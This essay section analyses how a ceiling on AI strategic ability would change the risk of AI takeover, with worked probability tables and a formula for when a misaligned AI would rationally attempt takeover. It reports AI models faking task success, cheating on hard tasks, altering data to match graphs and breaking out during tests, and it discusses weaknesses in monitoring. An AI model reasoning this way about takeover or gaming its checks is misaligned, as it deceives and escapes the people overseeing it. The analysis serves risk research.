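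People who resisted with their own AI would also have a higher score. If their AI was as good as the attacker's and they could trust it, they would have 100 in verifiable skill and 1 in unverifiable skill. The two sides would then be equal in every row under a human-level ceiling. Under a shortfall, people would be ahead in every row, though only barely in the first.

No single row describes takeover as a whole. An AI that wants an electrician can pay for one, so in that case money almost fully replaces persuasion. But if an AI has a secret store of software flaws and must decide whether to use them this month or wait a year, being able to find more flaws helps little with the decision.

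### Joint and alternative requirements

The same disagreement often appears as an argument over whether a takeover needs several things to go right or could happen in any of several ways. If it needs five things to go right, each with an independent 50% chance, it has about a 3% chance of succeeding. If there are instead five independent ways to take over, each with a 3% chance, the chance that at least one works is about 15%. An AI's weaknesses are therefore much more reassuring to someone who thinks a takeover requires all of the skills than to someone who thinks any one of them could be enough.

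One objection to taking comfort from jaggedness is that nobody has a reliable list of what a takeover requires. A skill that looks essential may have a substitute that no one has thought of, so low scores on tests of that skill could be falsely reassuring. But tests could also overstate the risk, because a takeover may depend on some dull ability that nobody thinks to test and that AI may be bad at. For example, agents running a simulated vending machine lost money because they couldn't reliably keep track of deliveries, a skill that isn't among Bostrom's six superpowers.

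Both ways of counting seem right, but at different levels. The skills within a route are mostly needed together, since an AI that hacks its way to power has to break in, stay hidden and choose good targets. The routes themselves are alternatives, so one can estimate a ceiling's effect by asking how much it would weaken each route and adding up the risk that remains.

### Adding up the routes

The next table uses invented numbers for a hypothetical person who thinks the chance of a takeover without a ceiling is 16%, and divides it among four routes according to which would happen first.

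| Route | Risk without a ceiling, in percentage points | Fraction left under a ceiling | Risk with a ceiling, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI wins by superior strategy | 5 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| AI wins by hacking and numbers | 3 | 0.7 | 2.1 |
| People lead and AI helps them | 4 | 0.9 | 3.6 |
| People hand over control gradually | 4 | 1 | 4.0 |
| Total | 16 | | 10.7 |

The fractions are guesses, but their order can be explained. An AI that relied on outwitting everyone would lose most of its advantage, though it might still succeed by luck. One that relied on hacking would choose its targets less well. Human plotters would lose the brilliant advice but could manage with their own judgement, as plotters always have. The gradual handover wouldn't slow down if companies and governments were content with judgement as good as their own staff's.

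In this example, the ceiling removes a third of the risk. Now suppose that someone else also puts the total at 16%, but attributes nearly all of it to strategy, assigning 13 points to the first route and 1 to each of the others. With the same fractions, the remaining risk is 2.6 + 0.7 + 0.9 + 1.0 = 5.2 points, so the ceiling removes two-thirds. The second person should therefore find the ceiling twice as reassuring as the first does, even though they agree on the total risk and on what a ceiling would do to each route.

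A shortfall would reduce the risk more. If it cut the fractions to 0.05, 0.3, 0.8 and 0.8, the first person would be left with about 7.6 points and the second with about 2.6. The last fraction is below 1 here because people would probably not give some jobs to an AI that was plainly worse at them.

These sums leave out any risk that shifts from a blocked route to the others. An AI that could not win by strategy might win later by another route, or people might hand control to it anyway. If a quarter of the risk removed from the first route shifted to the others, the totals would be 11.7 and 7.8 instead of 10.7 and 5.2.

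The result also depends on how well other skills can replace strategy. Someone who thinks speed and better weapons could make up for most of the lost strategic ability might raise the first fraction from 0.2 to 0.6. That would raise the first person's total only from 10.7 to 12.7, but it would double the second person's, from 5.2 to 10.4. People who think takeover depends almost entirely on strategy expect a ceiling to reduce the risk most, but their estimates also depend most on whether other skills can replace strategy.

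### Failed attempts and early attacks

A ceiling would also change how often AI systems tried to take over and how often they failed. A misaligned AI that chooses rationally will compare three outcomes: taking over, trying and failing, and carrying on as it is. If it values them at *W*, *F* and *B*, it should try only if its chance of success is greater than

(B − F) / (W − F).

Suppose an AI values a successful takeover at 100, a failed one at 0, and its present situation at 60. It should wait until its chance of success reaches 60%. Older arguments about AI takeover mostly assumed a machine that could win easily and in many different ways. Its chance of success would be close to 100%, so even a slight preference for ruling the world would be enough to motivate an attempt. Under a ceiling, the odds would usually be worse, and the AI's other preferences would matter more. Developers could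 make an attempt less attractive by giving the AI more of what it wants in its present situation. If that raised the situation's value from 60 to 80, the AI would wait for an 80% chance. An AI might also refuse to take some of the steps a takeover requires, much as a person may want the money in a bank but be unwilling to rob it.

The AI has to estimate its own chances of success, and a ceiling would limit its ability to do so. Suppose that its real chance is 20%, it will attack only if it thinks its chance is at least 60%, and its estimates are typically off by 30 percentage points. If the errors follow a bell curve, it will wrongly decide to attack about 9% of the time. With errors of only 10 points, it would almost never make that mistake.

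Having several AI systems would make this worse. If 20 systems with different training each made their own estimate, the chance that at least one attacked too early would be about 85%, because the most overconfident system would determine when an attack happened. Thousands of copies of one model would raise that chance much less, since they would tend to make the same error.

With a ceiling, there might therefore be more attacks but fewer successful ones. Failed attacks could still be terrible, but they would also show people what misaligned AI was trying to do while there was still time to act. An AI with excellent judgement would avoid giving people that warning.

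How useful the warnings would be depends on the response. Pessimists expect that even a failed takeover that killed people would lead to a few days of headlines, an argument about whether technology is good or bad, and fixes for the particular flaws involved. The incidents of 2026 did far less harm but drew a somewhat better response. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing some of their training to improve safety. The incidents and the speed of AI progress also persuaded a number of researchers and industry leaders that AI development should slow down soon. Even so, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported in November that Anthropic was developing AI twice as fast as the year before.

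People also have to find the warnings. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company first searched about 141,000 records of tests in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet. The search found three break-ins but missed a set of records containing a fourth, which staff came across weeks later while collecting material for METR. Anthropic then searched 481 million records. A simple scan picked out 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The review found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. This is reassuring about models that don't try to hide, but it would be less reassuring if Claude had a reason to protect other copies of itself, because nobody could read 9.2 million records to check its work.

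A ceiling might also give people more time. Christiano thought in 2022 that AI's relative strength at short, well-defined tasks and a deliberate decision to build narrow systems could together significantly delay when alignment problems became fatal, though not indefinitely. The extra time would be most useful if people used it to guard against the routes to takeover that a ceiling leaves open, such as AI-assisted coups.

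### Would sloppy work spoil a takeover?

In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026), Ryan Greenblatt wrote that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, which newer models have since replaced, often skipped the hard parts of long, difficult tasks and reported success. When asked to convert a program to a different way of running, Opus 4.5 wrote new versions of most of the functions but left the program using the old ones. The existing tests passed because nothing they tested had changed. On some kinds of very hard task, Opus 4.6 cheated well over half the time.

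The models usually admitted what they had done when Greenblatt asked directly, so he does not think they were carrying out a secret plan. He calls the behaviour *apparent-success-seeking*, meaning that the AI tries to look successful. He suspects it comes from training on tasks that are hard to check, where looking successful earns the same reward as succeeding.

A commenter on *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* drew a hopeful conclusion from this. They argued that any AI takeover would involve a large conspiracy among AI agents, and they knew of no conspiracy in history that had succeeded with such careless members. Since most things in the real world are hard to check, they thought a "conspiracy of lazy minions" who imitate work instead of doing it would surely fail.

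The reply was that the takeover argument concerned much more capable systems, and that even today's models try extremely hard at difficult tasks when the results are easy to check. The risk depends on why the work is sloppy. An AI that can't do a job well will also do it badly during a takeover, but one that can, and cuts corners because its graders don't notice, would have strong reason to be careful when its own success was at stake. The example was AI systems able to run all the research and manufacturing for a robot army. Their owners could see whether the robots worked, so training could make the AI good at building them, even if it still produced poor safety research.

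The reader was not persuaded, and thought people should assume by default that jaggedness will persist. Equipping an army involves many decisions that are hard to check, such as which suppliers to trust, and other AI systems might be trying to swindle the buyer. The reader mentioned Elizabeth Holmes, who kept up a complicated deception about her company's "revolutionary" blood test for years but failed because the test never worked. The reader also doubted that people would let AI run everything while it was still worse than they were at so many tasks.

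Much of this disagreement was about whether AI will soon surpass people at nearly everything. If there were a lasting ceiling, it would not, and how much the risk fell would depend on how low the ceiling was. Skilled people can equip armies, with some waste and fraud, so an AI that matched them probably could too. An AI well below their level might build a force that looked impressive but didn't work. It might not discover this until it attacked, just as the US Navy did not learn how bad its torpedoes were until it was at war.

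AI systems that each cared about their own apparent success would also have trouble trusting one another. Developers might be able to reward some for reporting others. But an AI rewarded for raising alarms may raise many false ones, and people would struggle to tell which alarms were real when they couldn't check the work themselves.

### The cost to alignment research

Alignment research, the work of making AI pursue the goals people intend, is partly an unverifiable domain, so a ceiling that made misaligned AI less dangerous could also make it more common.

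According to Greenblatt, the best current plan is to automate much of safety research, probably in a great hurry, and then hand almost all of it to AI. If the first systems given the work are trustworthy and wise enough, they can make sure their successors are too. But judging whether a successor can be trusted is a confusing, open-ended task, the kind on which Greenblatt found the models least reliable. He expects the gap between easily checked work and other work to grow as AI does more of both, so that safety research falls further behind the research that makes AI more capable.

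Carlsmith has also written about automating alignment research, which he divides into empirical and conceptual work. An experiment can show whether a new training method makes a model cheat less often. Whether that result tells us anything about a much more powerful model is a conceptual question that neither an experiment nor a proof can settle today. He hopes that AI could do a great deal of empirical work first and that the results would make it safer to automate the conceptual work. A ceiling would do little harm to the empirical work, but the conceptual work would improve little.

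Bad research can be hard to spot even in a field with clear standards. A comment under *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* quotes Matthew Schwartz, a Harvard physicist who used Claude to write a theoretical paper. Claude adjusted numbers to make graphs match instead of looking for the errors. It also left out one source of uncertainty because it seemed too large, then altered a curve to make it smoother. Schwartz realised that every step would need checking. An expert can do that for one physics paper, but not for thousands of papers on a subject where experts disagree about what a right answer would look like.

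Using a second AI as a reviewer helps only partly. Greenblatt roughly estimates that his best combination of instructions and reviewers solved about 80% of one problem and about 50% of another. The reviewers sometimes accepted the first AI's flattering account of its work. They also seemed to judge a project less well when the first AI had already used similar reviews to guide its work.

Companies have a strong motive to fix whatever annoys their customers. Greenblatt gave a 70% chance that the problems he had described would become much less common within a year on tasks about as hard to check as his own. But he thought they would very likely persist on tasks where experts often disagree and checking is nearly as hard as doing the work. Another commenter described a worse possibility, in which AI stops trying to mislead people but still can't solve the hardest alignment problems. It might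 then produce solutions that convince both its users and itself, with fewer signs that anything was wrong.

Some of this work may become easier to check with time. One reader noted that nobody may be able to judge a strategic memo on the day it arrives, but six months later its predictions will have come true or not. Developers could collect such results and train on them. This would help with forecasts about the next model, but not much with judging whether a safety method will still work on an AI strong enough to take over, because people might get the answer too late to use it. Others hope to restate parts of alignment as mathematics, so that a computer can check AI's answers. A proof would settle the mathematical question, but people would still have to judge whether it was the right question.

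A rough calculation shows how much more likely the ceiling would have to make misalignment to cancel its own benefit. Here the risk is the chance that powerful AI is misaligned, multiplied by the chance that a misaligned AI takes over. In the first example above, the ceiling reduced the risk from 16 points to 10.7. It would cancel that reduction if it also made misalignment one and a half times as likely, for instance 30% instead of 20%. In the example where takeover depended almost entirely on strategy, the chance of misalignment would have to more than triple, from 20% to over 60%.

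A ceiling would also make the alignment problem easier in one respect. Greenblatt is most worried about AI that is wildly better than people at everything, and he thinks keeping the chance of takeover by such an AI below even 30% would take large advances in alignment. Under a lasting ceiling, people would never have to control anything that could outwit them in politics or war, although they would still have to control a superhuman programmer. They could also do the conceptual research themselves about as well as AI could, only more slowly. The slower research therefore seems unlikely to cancel the whole benefit of a ceiling, but it could cancel a good part of it, especially if companies kept building more capable systems without waiting for the research.

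### What limited ability does today

Anthropic already relies on its models' limits when it assesses their risk. In August 2026, the company raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security writer's commentary. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues first that the company's models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", which would help them do harm unnoticed. It also argues that severe, hidden misalignment affecting everything a model does is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably prevent catastrophic harm from less pervasive misalignment. The report concedes that covert capabilities may be stronger than the company believes and might change suddenly as models grow.

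METR's Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes examined this argument in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). They agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples left out of the public version also made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders could tell.

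The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have blocked publication or removed passages, but Jurkovic and colleagues say it removed nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions.

Their judgement supports the idea that an AI's weak abilities can keep people safe even when its alignment is doubtful. But it covers only the models of one summer, and a ceiling would preserve only some of their weaknesses. A computer can partly grade how well an AI hides from monitoring software, so AI could become much better at hiding without becoming better at strategy. Other weaknesses could disappear in the same way while the ceiling on strategy held.

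It would also be hard to tell when that had happened. Cotra writes that there is no settled way to measure whether increasingly powerful AI might try to escape human control or take control from humans, and that companies may have just taught their models to do well on the available tests. The field is young, and METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes the organisation's first attempt to assess this danger across several companies, a pilot involving AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

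### How far to move an existing estimate

In his 2022 reply to Barak and Edelman, Christiano agreed that AI would more likely than not fail to take over the world, but he did not find a risk below 50% very comforting. He estimated the risk at 10% to 20%, depending on what one counts, and considered it the largest single part of the total risk to humanity's survival. He thought many of their points lowered the risk, but he saw most of them as adjustments to such an estimate, whose size depends on what the person making it has already taken into account.

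That last condition also matters for a ceiling. Suppose someone puts the risk at 15% and already thinks there is a 30% chance of a lasting ceiling. The 15% is then an average over worlds with and without a ceiling. If a ceiling removes a third of the risk, the estimate must be about 16.7% without a ceiling and 11.1% with one. Learning for certain that there was a ceiling should therefore lower this person's estimate from 15% to about 11%, not 10%. If a ceiling removes two-thirds of the risk, the estimate should fall to about 6%.

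Someone who already considered a ceiling 80% likely would lower their risk estimate less on learning that one exists. Their estimate would fall from 15% to about 14% if a ceiling removed a third of the risk, and to about 11% if it removed two-thirds.
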